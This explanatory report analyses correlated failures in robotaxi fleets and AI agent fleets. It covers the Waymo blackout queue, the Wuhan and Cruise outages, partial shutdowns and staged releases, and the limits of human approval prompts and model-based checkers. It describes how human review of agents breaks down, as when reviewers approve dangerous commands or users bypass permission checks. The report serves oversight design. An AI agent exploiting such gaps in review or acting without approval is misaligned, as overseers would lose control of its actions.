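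A label based on agents' usual job can still miss other agents that share a faulty tool. Suppose an online retailer has 400 agents labeled "refunds", and a faulty update to its refund tool pays every customer twice. An engineer freezes the "refunds" type, and all 400 stop. But 50 agents labeled "customer chat" can also use the tool. They each issue 12 refunds an hour, so together they go on making 600 duplicate payments an hour.

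The engineer notices and revokes the key that the agents use for the payment system. The duplicate payments end, but another 30 agents were using the same key to cancel orders placed with stolen cards. Those orders now go through because this time the label was too broad. If the retailer had given the refund tool its own key before the fault appeared, the engineer could have revoked only that key and left the fraud checks running.

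A government official ordering a partial stop, for instance under the graduated measures in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would know much less than the retailer's engineer. The official could name a company, a model or a kind of use, but the operator would decide which running programs fitted the description. The DMV reduces this problem for robotaxis by making companies declare in advance the roads, hours and conditions in which their cars will operate, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. An equivalent declaration for agents would list the tools, accounts and purposes of each type, which an official could cite when ordering a stop.

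## Getting a human answer in time

Robotaxis also stop without an order. A car that has requested help from a remote assistant may block the road until the assistant replies.

Part of that wait is network delay, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the operations center. Another part is queueing delay, the time the request waits for a free assistant. The assistant then needs time to understand the scene and reply. Senator Markey paid close attention to network delay in his investigation of remote assistance, but it is usually a fraction of a second. Queueing delay was the main problem in the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025.

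### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a January 30 filing with the CPUC that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

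They also worked for the first few hours of this one. Some lights went out as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning cars to their depots, but only because its own facilities were losing power.

At about 5 PM requests rose far above their usual level. Assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

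Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it doesn't account for how long the cars were stopped. A car that stood in an intersection for 50 minutes and then drove away counts the same as one that left after two. The CPUC's judge had asked how long the stops lasted, and Waymo didn't say in its answer. But Waymo gave reasons why the figure of 1,593 may overstate the problem. Some cars had stopped for ordinary traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and the company can't be certain that every car needed the help it received.

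The city's dispatch center called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times that evening, and one of those calls was the 53-minute hold. Mayor Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly and reached them almost at once, The Voice of San Francisco reported. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

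SFCTA also reports Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests from cars slowed answers on the hotline. The city therefore couldn't get around the queue by calling. Separate staff who answered only officials would have kept the hotline working even while the cars waited.

### Why the counts differ

Several accounts of the blackout mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentioned "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. Waymo had 829 cars in the area during the whole period, so there were almost two stops per car on average, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

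| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 PM |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in that area and period |
| More than 7,000 | Dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 62 | Retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks |
| 2 | Cars that first responders moved by hand, as far as Waymo knows |
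| 31 | Calls from the city's dispatch center to Waymo's hotline |

City officials said that people had to move more than 60 cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is consistent with Waymo's statement that first responders moved two, because a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks had made 62 retrievals. SFCTA counted at least 63, including at least two by first responders. Either figure fits the filing, since less than 4% of 1,593 stops is at most 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

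### A worked example of the queue

A simple calculation shows how requests that staff normally answer within seconds can leave hundreds of cars stopped. Waymo declined to give the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, so every figure here except the 829 cars is an assumption. The calculation also uses that number loosely, because the cars were not all in the area at once.

Suppose each car drives for 10 minutes and then reaches a dark traffic light where it needs an answer. Ten assistants who each clear three requests a minute can clear 30 a minute in total. The fleet generates about 83 requests a minute at first, so the queue grows quickly, but it can't grow forever because a waiting car makes no new requests.

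The queue settles when requests arrive as fast as the assistants clear them. At 30 cars a minute, the assistants need 829/30 minutes, or about 27.6, to serve every car once. In that time each car drives for 10 minutes, waits for W minutes and spends a third of a minute getting its answer:

N/30 = 10 + W + 1/3, where N = 829

The wait, W, is therefore about 17 minutes. At any moment, about 300 cars are driving, 10 are getting an answer and 519 are stopped in the queue.

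| Change | Wait for each answer | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 17 minutes | About 519 |
| Twice as many staff | About 3.5 minutes | About 209 |
| Half as many requests per minute of driving | About 7 minutes | About 219 |
| Both | Little or none | Few |

Doubling the staff shortens each wait more than halving the requests does, but halving the requests also makes waits less frequent, so the two changes leave nearly the same number of cars stopped. For a fire engine trying to get through, the number of stopped cars probably matters more than how long any one of them has waited.

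Drone researchers measure this limit with "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026) describes it as an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on how long each drone runs and how long each interaction takes. Here a car needs 20 seconds of help in every 10 minutes and 20 seconds, so one assistant can serve at most 31 cars and ten can serve 310. Each car beyond 310 adds two seconds to everyone's wait.

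Earlier in the day, the same ten people would have seemed like more than enough. If each car needed help only once every two hours, the ten would be busy less than a quarter of the time. Assuming cars reached the dark lights at random times, about 330 would be standing still within ten minutes of the start of the surge in requests. Waymo's real surge was probably more gradual, but about 55 minutes passed between its start and the suspension.

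### Waymo's fixes

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. Koopman said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Koopman added that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

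The worked example supports this diagnosis, since every car in it does what its designers intended and most of the fleet still stops. But the software's design also contributed. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant replies, but according to the CPUC filing, a car at a dark traffic light waits for the assistant. This was a cautious choice for a single car, but it caused a traffic jam when hundreds of cars waited at once.

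Waymo has since changed several parts of this process. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product manager, told the city's March hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

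The company also said it had trained its hotline staff further, set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, and improved staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added.

Reducing the requests is probably the most dependable of these fixes, because Waymo doesn't have to find dozens of trained assistants on a Saturday evening. It also removes a safety check. Waymo introduced the confirmations to keep cars from entering intersections at the wrong moment, and the software will now make more of those decisions without confirmation. The cars crossed 7,000 dark lights, which suggests that the software usually handles them correctly, but that figure doesn't show how many crossings would have gone wrong without an assistant.

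The fix also covers only dark traffic lights. The July 4 gridlock near the Golden Gate Bridge came from crowded streets, so an alert that counts requests about dark lights would not have detected it. A broader alert could track how long cars wait for an answer, whatever they ask about.

In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) defends cars that request help, arguing that a well-designed system recognizes the limits of its competence, since the alternatives are to freeze or to guess. That is a good argument on an ordinary day, but during the blackout, a car that requested help and got no answer also froze. Miller's point that regulators have been slow to treat remote assistance as public infrastructure that needs coordinated planning is more relevant to the blackout.

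### What companies told Senator Markey about delay

Companies gave figures for network delay in their answers to Markey's questions. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a message takes 100 to 140 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to travel one way at May Mobility, with a worst case of 500, and 200 milliseconds at Nuro. At Motional, it takes 300 milliseconds from the car to the staff and 80 in the other direction. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those in the Philippines. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

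Markey's office considers these differences a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies' remote staff do not drive the cars, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

Network delay can still cause errors when the scene is changing. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles, describes one case in Axios' *Which way, Waymo?* (2026). A remote worker told a Waymo car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video feed, but the light had already turned red.

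Waymo's network delay to the Philippines, a quarter of a second, makes almost no difference to a car stopped at a dead traffic light. The 17-minute wait in the worked example is about 4,000 times as long. Jain told the city's supervisors that the location of the assistants "had no implications" for the outage, which is plausible as far as network delay goes.

In its letter, Waymo separates network delay from the time it takes to assign a request, review it and answer. The company says the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average. An average over millions of miles can stay low even if answers are slow on one bad evening, because the many quick answers on ordinary days outweigh the slow ones.

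On March 31, Senator Edward J. Markey announced plans for a bill that would set standards for network delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A limit on network delay would not have shortened the queue in San Francisco. A limit on the total time from a car's request to a human's answer would address the queue more directly, especially if companies had to report their slowest response times as well as the average. California's 30-second rule doesn't set such a limit, because it covers calls from officials, not requests from cars.

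### Staffing for an ordinary day

Waymo bases its staffing on past requests by city and time of day and on forecasts of trips and mileage. It has roughly 70 assistants on duty, about half in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The company expects fewer requests per mile as its software improves.

Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Improvements like this let a company employ fewer people per car, but they also leave less spare capacity for a day when every car needs help, unless the company plans for such days separately.

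Some companies have described ways to keep a staff shortage from causing a traffic jam. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more people, transfers work to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service shortens the queue because fewer cars make requests.

Aurora's driverless trucks are instead meant to carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers (Aurora, 2026). A robotaxi that pulled over after a minute without an answer would still be stuck, but it might not block an intersection. In a gridlocked city, however, it might not find anywhere to pull over.

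More powerful remote controls could help with cars that cannot recover by themselves. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that first responders had to deal with the car in many of the incidents it examined, and suggested that better remote assistance and remote driving could spare them some of this work. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, partly to avoid waiting for a first responder. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Such controls would do little to shorten a long queue of requests, since moving a car remotely probably takes longer than answering a request for guidance.

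### Time to understand the scene

An assistant who picks up a request has usually not been watching that car. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on experts to break the work into steps. The assistant receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the car, and assesses the situation before starting to help. A fast network speeds up the connection but not the assessment.

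Most experiments on this kind of delay have studied drivers inside the car. Typically, a volunteer in a simulator lets the car drive itself, sometimes while doing another task, and researchers measure how long the person takes to resume control after a signal. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed such studies and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Urgent situations generally made people faster, and demanding side tasks slowed them.

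Some drivers take much longer than the average to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in a 2017 study of non-urgent takeovers by Eriksson and Stanton, who argued that researchers should report the full range for this reason. Other work found that a quick takeover isn't necessarily safe, because the driver may take the wheel before understanding the situation.

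These numbers probably understate how much time a remote assistant needs. A driver in the car can look up and see the whole street, while an assistant has to work out the scene from camera images. But the assistant is usually helping a stationary car, so a few extra seconds are less dangerous.

Those seconds matter much more when there is a queue. If the assistants in the worked example needed 30 seconds per answer instead of 20, they would clear 20 requests a minute, and the wait would rise from about 17 minutes to about 31. A blackout could easily slow them down this much, because a dark, crowded intersection is harder to assess than an ordinary one.

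Two experiments more closely resemble the work in an operations center. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles through road works. Participants received requests from several vehicles in parallel, so the researchers could measure how well one person managed them. The study also raises the problem of the time and attention a person loses when switching from one vehicle's situation to another's.

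*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had people watch for hazards while supervising ground vehicles and aircraft, and measured their grasp of the situation and their workload with two standard rating scales. The paper describes a problem that Cummings also observed among military drone crews. People lose attention during long quiet periods, then suddenly need all of it in a rare emergency. Waymo's assistants avoid part of this problem because they only answer requests, but they can still go from a quiet shift to an overwhelming one within minutes, as they did in the blackout.

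The companies have better data than these experiments. Motional evaluates its staff partly on how long they take to connect to a car and resolve its request, and Waymo measures handling time as well as correctness, but neither gave Markey detailed figures. Timing staff may tempt them to answer before they understand the scene. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a tired worker who presses "proceed" because a call center timer is running out. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining, which gives its staff a reason to be careful.

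### Reviewers for 10,000 agents

A company that requires a person to approve certain actions by its AI agents can end up with the same kind of queue. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents, and each works for an hour and then waits for a one-minute review. Each cycle takes 61 minutes, so about 164 requests arrive every minute, enough to keep 164 reviewers constantly busy. Staffing this around the clock would take almost 700 employees working 40-hour weeks.

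Now suppose that a widely used website changes its login page, and every agent needs help after 10 minutes instead of 60. The company would need about 909 reviewers to keep up. With only 164, each agent would wait about 50 minutes for an answer, and about 8,200 of the 10,000 would be idle at any moment. The same arithmetic applies in a blackout.

An idle agent doesn't block traffic, and the operator can often set a safe default in advance, such as refusing the action if nobody answers within five minutes and letting the agent move on to other work. A robotaxi in the middle of an intersection has no option that causes as little disruption.

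For this to work, an unanswered request has to count as a refusal. An operator that let unanswered requests go ahead would get rid of its queue, but its agents would act without review when they most needed help.

### How often people approve or interrupt agents

Many products avoid a central queue by having each user approve their own agents' actions. The user is often already at the computer and knows the task, but keeping their attention through dozens or hundreds of requests is difficult.

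Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains some of the best data on this. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it prompts the user for approval before taking certain actions, and users approved 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suspected that many people were clicking through without reading, though the high approval rate doesn't show this by itself, since most of the actions were probably safe.

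To test this, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which gave it a reason to stress the weakness of human review. But even if real users caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss more than half of them.

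These results make the 164 reviewers look less useful. Together, the reviewers would handle almost 10,000 requests an hour. If one in a thousand were dangerous and the reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, they would stop one or two dangerous actions an hour and approve eight or nine. Professional reviewers might do better, but they would also see far more than 50 requests in a shift.

People also turn off permission prompts that come too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% as they gain experience.

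But the study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, or, in Koopman's terms, from deciders to supervisors. This works only while they are watching, and a person with 50 agents running can't watch them all.

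Agents also stop on their own. On the hardest tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An operator can use these pauses to send reviewers to the agents that need them. But if all the agents share a misunderstanding, they may all pause at once and overwhelm the reviewers, or none may pause because none detects the error.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach, but people still seem to engage more with a few large decisions than with a long series of small ones. A company with 10,000 agents could have its reviewers check plans and a short list of irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, so that they have fewer requests to review and more time for each one.

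## Preparing for a fault that hits every unit at once

Most of Waymo's cars would have kept moving during the San Francisco blackout if the company had had more remote staff or the cars had sent them fewer requests. Other faults leave remote staff unable to help, because they have lost contact with the cars or no command they can send will restart the cars. An operator has to prepare for those faults before they happen.

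### Where shared faults come from

A correlated failure can start in the software every unit runs, a service they all depend on, or an event outside the fleet.

Every car running a faulty software release has the same error, but the cars don't necessarily fail at the same moment, because most errors need a trigger. The flaw behind Waymo's school bus recall, for example, appeared only when a car encountered a stopped school bus. An error in handling dates, however, could stop the whole fleet at midnight.

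When a shared service such as the operator's server or a mobile phone network goes down, every car that needs it has a problem within minutes, even if the driving software is working properly.

An outside event, such as the blackout, causes the same problem for many cars at once. It can also take down a service they share, as when a festival crowd overloads the phone network. An operator can replace a faulty software release with the previous one, but that doesn't help in an earthquake, so no single defense covers all these cases.

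### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan, a large city in central China. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

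Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer later said that the fault had affected at least 100 robotaxis (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)). Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the robotaxis, but police reported no injuries.

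One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, as Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer, and the app kept showing the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

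Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the same button and got out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). But one said that the SOS calls kept cutting off and that it took more than 20 calls to customer service to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Either too few people were answering or the fault had also disrupted the emergency calls.

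Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had suspended its service throughout Wuhan and that China had frozen new permits for driverless cars. Users could book rides again in a few outer districts in August. But 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that in late November the company was running road tests in one zone to prepare for a phased return, so it is unclear how much of the service had resumed.

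### What is known about the cause

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The police preliminarily called it a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. On April 2 an employee of the city's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings. 金融科技日报 reported that by early September Apollo Go had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. No official findings seem to have appeared since.

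On Baidu's May earnings call, chief executive Robin Li spoke of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and called Apollo Go's safety record industry leading, but did not mention the outage (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

Many reports nevertheless blame a failure in the cloud, the remote servers that the cars communicate with. This is plausible but unconfirmed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped under a "minimum risk" rule, but it names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, inferring this from how many cars had stopped at once. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also considered flaws in the algorithms possible.

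The closest the company has come to an explanation is the "network issue" passengers heard about that night. That could mean a problem with the mobile network, Baidu's servers or the connection between them.

The number of cars that stopped is also puzzling. If the whole fleet had lost a service it needed, more than about a tenth of the cars should have stopped. Many cars may have been parked or charging, the failed service may have covered only part of the fleet, or the true number of stopped cars may have been well above 100. Until the findings are public, other operators can't tell which precaution would have prevented the outage.

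### Cruise's stalls in 2022 and 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had similar trouble in San Francisco four years earlier. On May 18, 2022, it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the riders. They also lost the system for steering stopped cars to the side of the road, so the failure that stranded the cars also disabled the main tool for moving them. Cruise said its fallback systems had let the stuck cars pull over.

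On June 28, 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. As many as 20 of them jammed downtown streets. The Washington Times (2022) reported that in September the CPUC was examining further stalls.

Another group of about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district on August 11, 2023, the day after state regulators approved a larger robotaxi service. Cruise blamed poor wireless service, and police confirmed that the crowd at a music festival had caused network trouble, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). Several more stalled cars held up traffic near the festival, a few miles away. Fortune (2023) reported that an officer there drove one car out of the way but could not get control of the others.

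Within a week, Cruise changed its explanation of the North Beach stall and said that pedestrians had deliberately interfered with the cars, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). Its first explanation, that a festival had overloaded the network, had seemed convincing, and police had confirmed it. The change is a good reason to be cautious about the cloud explanation for Wuhan, which has less evidence to support it.

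### Why averages hide a shared fault

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. The average number of stalls is:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 a day

If the cars stall independently, the daily number stays close to this average. No car stalls on about 37% of days, and five or more stall on the same day about once every nine months.

Now suppose the only possible fault stops all 1,000 cars together, also with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000. The average is still one stall a day, but most days have none, and the city loses the whole fleet about once every 2.7 years on average.

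| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stalls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no stalls | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year with no stalls | Practically zero | 69% |
| Ten or more cars stall on the same day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 2.7 years |

The fleet with the shared fault will probably get through its first year without a stall, while the other fleet has about 365. Anyone comparing their first-year records would wrongly conclude that the fleet with the shared fault is more reliable.

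Comparing the averages is misleading because 1,000 stalls at once do far more harm than 1,000 stalls spread over almost three years. If the city has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car, clearing 1,000 cars at once takes 50 hours. Traffic can also usually get around one stalled car, but it may have no way around several.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Suppose nine-tenths of the stalls are independent and the rest come from a shared fault that stops every car once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The company then eliminates 90% of the independent stalls. Its average falls from 1 stall a day to 0.19, a drop of 81%, but the chance of the whole fleet stopping at once does not change. If the company also buys more cars because of its better record, the shared fault will stop more of them.

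Average safety figures have the same weakness. In November 2026 Li told a business summit that robotaxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026)). Even if that is right, it is little help in judging the risk of another outage like the one in Wuhan, which caused no reported injuries and so would add nothing to a count of injuries per kilometer. After the outage, Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless cars may be safer on average but could "still go wrong in completely new ways", The Next Web reported.

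A regulator could see more of this risk if operators also had to report the largest number of cars stopped at once and how long it took to clear them. But the number stopped at once would probably stay low until the first shared fault, so the regulator would also need to ask what could stop the whole fleet.

### Staged releases and mixed versions

In a staged release, the operator installs new software on a few cars, watches them, and then gradually extends it to the rest. If the new version stops every car as soon as the software starts running, and the first stage has ten cars, only those ten stall.

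A small first stage of a rollout can miss rare errors. Suppose a new software version gives each car a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling per day. With ten cars, the operator has only about a 1% chance of seeing a stall in one day. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator needs about 3,000 car-days, which means 300 days with ten cars or 30 days with a hundred. Engineers would still have to work out whether the new software had caused the stall.

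An error that appears only in a blackout will go unnoticed in a staged rollout unless the power fails or engineers simulate an outage. Staging also delays good changes, so if the new version corrects a dangerous flaw, most of the fleet keeps that flaw during the early stages.

An operator can also keep two versions in service permanently. Suppose each runs on 500 cars and has its own 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a fault that stops all 500. The average is still one stalled car a day, but 500 cars now stop about every 500 days, instead of 1,000 cars every 1,000 days. This is probably better for the city, since a larger jam is disproportionately hard to clear, but the operator has more frequent failures and twice as much software to test.

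Running several versions helps only if they fail separately. Two releases from one company share most of their code and usually their servers. Cars from rival companies have less in common, but they may still use the same phone network, and they all have to deal with the same traffic light outages.

### Fallbacks that need no network

The simplest fallback for a car that loses its connection is to stop at once. If unconfirmed reports are right, cars doing this blocked the roads in Wuhan. A better fallback would take the car through the intersection, out of the fast lane and into a parking space.

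China is moving toward requiring something like this. In June 2026, drafters finished a mandatory national standard and submitted it for approval. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the standard allows remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it. If communications or remote assistance fail, the car must handle the situation itself, for example by making a safe stop.

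Much then depends on which stops count as safe. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, discusses this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published after the San Francisco blackout. Smith has spent four years pushing the industry to include a minimum standard in its definition of a minimal risk condition. Smith says a system arguably shouldn't qualify for the level of automation that robotaxi companies claim if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

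A car that keeps driving without a connection can't receive an emergency geofencing message or a command to stop, so its fallback should be to park nearby rather than finish a long trip. But in a citywide outage, hundreds of cars would need parking places at once.

The fallback is also shared software, so a flaw in it could appear in every car on the day the network fails. Since cars rarely use it, ordinary driving provides little evidence that it works. An operator could get better evidence by disconnecting a few cars in a controlled area.

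### Treating stalled cars as a group

Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, or several together. Smith argues this could be difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. Smith is describing a possible problem, not reporting how Waymo handled the blackout.

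Suppose six cars stand in a single lane, and the one at the front has broken down. The other five each send a request for help, and a different assistant answers each one. Each assistant sees a stationary vehicle ahead and directs the car around it, so all five cars try to enter the same gap. One person looking at the whole group would send a tow truck to the front car and move the last car out first, because it has room to leave.

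An operator could adopt a rule for clusters of stopped cars. For example, if three cars stop within 200 meters of one another in ten minutes, the operator would send no more cars there, assign the group to one person and alert the city. Such a rule might have helped in June 2022, when a San Francisco resident saw a Cruise car stopped in a crosswalk and, a few minutes later, two more stopped behind it. Another driverless car then drove up to the same spot, according to WIRED.

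The numbers in such a rule would need testing, because every concert will set off a threshold that is too low, and one that is too high will be reached only after the street is blocked. Diverted cars may also jam the next street. The operator also has to know where its cars are, which Cruise did not during its May 2022 outage. A simpler rule in the cars themselves, such as avoiding any street where another robotaxi is standing in a traffic lane, would work without a connection.

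Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overstretched recovery crews. They want local officials involved because those officials know the streets well but have little power over the companies.

### Shared faults in AI agents

AI agents are vulnerable to similar failures because they depend on a few large models. On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. These included ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' programs use to access OpenAI's models.

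OpenAI explained in its public report on the outage that its engineers had installed a new monitoring program on its server clusters. The program sent so many requests to the systems that manage those clusters that it overloaded them. OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the problem appeared only on large clusters. Stored copies of network addresses then hid the damage long enough for the installation to continue. When the engineers tried to remove the program, they couldn't reach the overloaded management systems they needed to do it.

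Staged release failed here because the early stage was too small and the warning came too late. The fault had also disabled the tools the engineers needed to fix it, much as had happened to Cruise's staff in May 2022. An operator of AI agents should therefore keep its stop controls on systems that will still work when the agents' usual servers fail.

| Defense | In an agent fleet | What it may miss |
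|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Move a few agents to a new model version first | Rare errors, or faults that appear only under heavy load |
| Version diversity | Keep another company's model ready | Errors that both models make |
| Fallback without a network | Have the surrounding program save the work and cancel scheduled jobs | Jobs on machines it can't reach |
| Cluster rule | Pause every agent that uses a tool when its failures pass a threshold | Errors that don't register as failures |

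A model from a second company protects well against an outage at the first, but less well against bad decisions, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

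Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures. The study covered older models and did not test agents on long tasks, so the 60% figure may not apply to today's fleets. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that a model from another developer will make different mistakes.

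A shared fault matters most when one model checks another's work. Suppose a fleet takes 10,000 actions, of which 500 are wrong. A checker that misses 5% of the errors lets 25 through. If the checker makes the same mistake as the agents in half of the 500 cases, at least 250 get through. Adding a third model with the same blind spots would not help much.

Agents can also prolong an outage by all trying to reconnect at once. If 10,000 agents retry in the same second, they may overload a server that has just come back. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the server receives about 17 requests a second. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this problem because, as with the cars in a single lane, it comes from many units acting together.

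## Deciding when to suspend the whole fleet

Staged releases and backup systems won't catch every shared fault. When one gets through, the operator has to decide whether to suspend all its units, usually before anyone knows the cause. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests from its cars surged. An operator can act faster if it has already decided what evidence justifies a suspension, which employees may order one, and what they should do if they aren't sure.

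### Evidence that other units share the fault

A fault in one unit is a reason to stop the others only if they probably share it. An operator can tow a robotaxi with a flat tire and leave the rest of the fleet on the road. But if a car drives into a flooded underpass because its software misclassifies water as dry road, a single incident can justify stopping the whole fleet.

Being unable to monitor the fleet can also justify suspending it. When Cruise lost contact with all its cars for 20 minutes in May 2022, its staff could not have seen a second problem developing.

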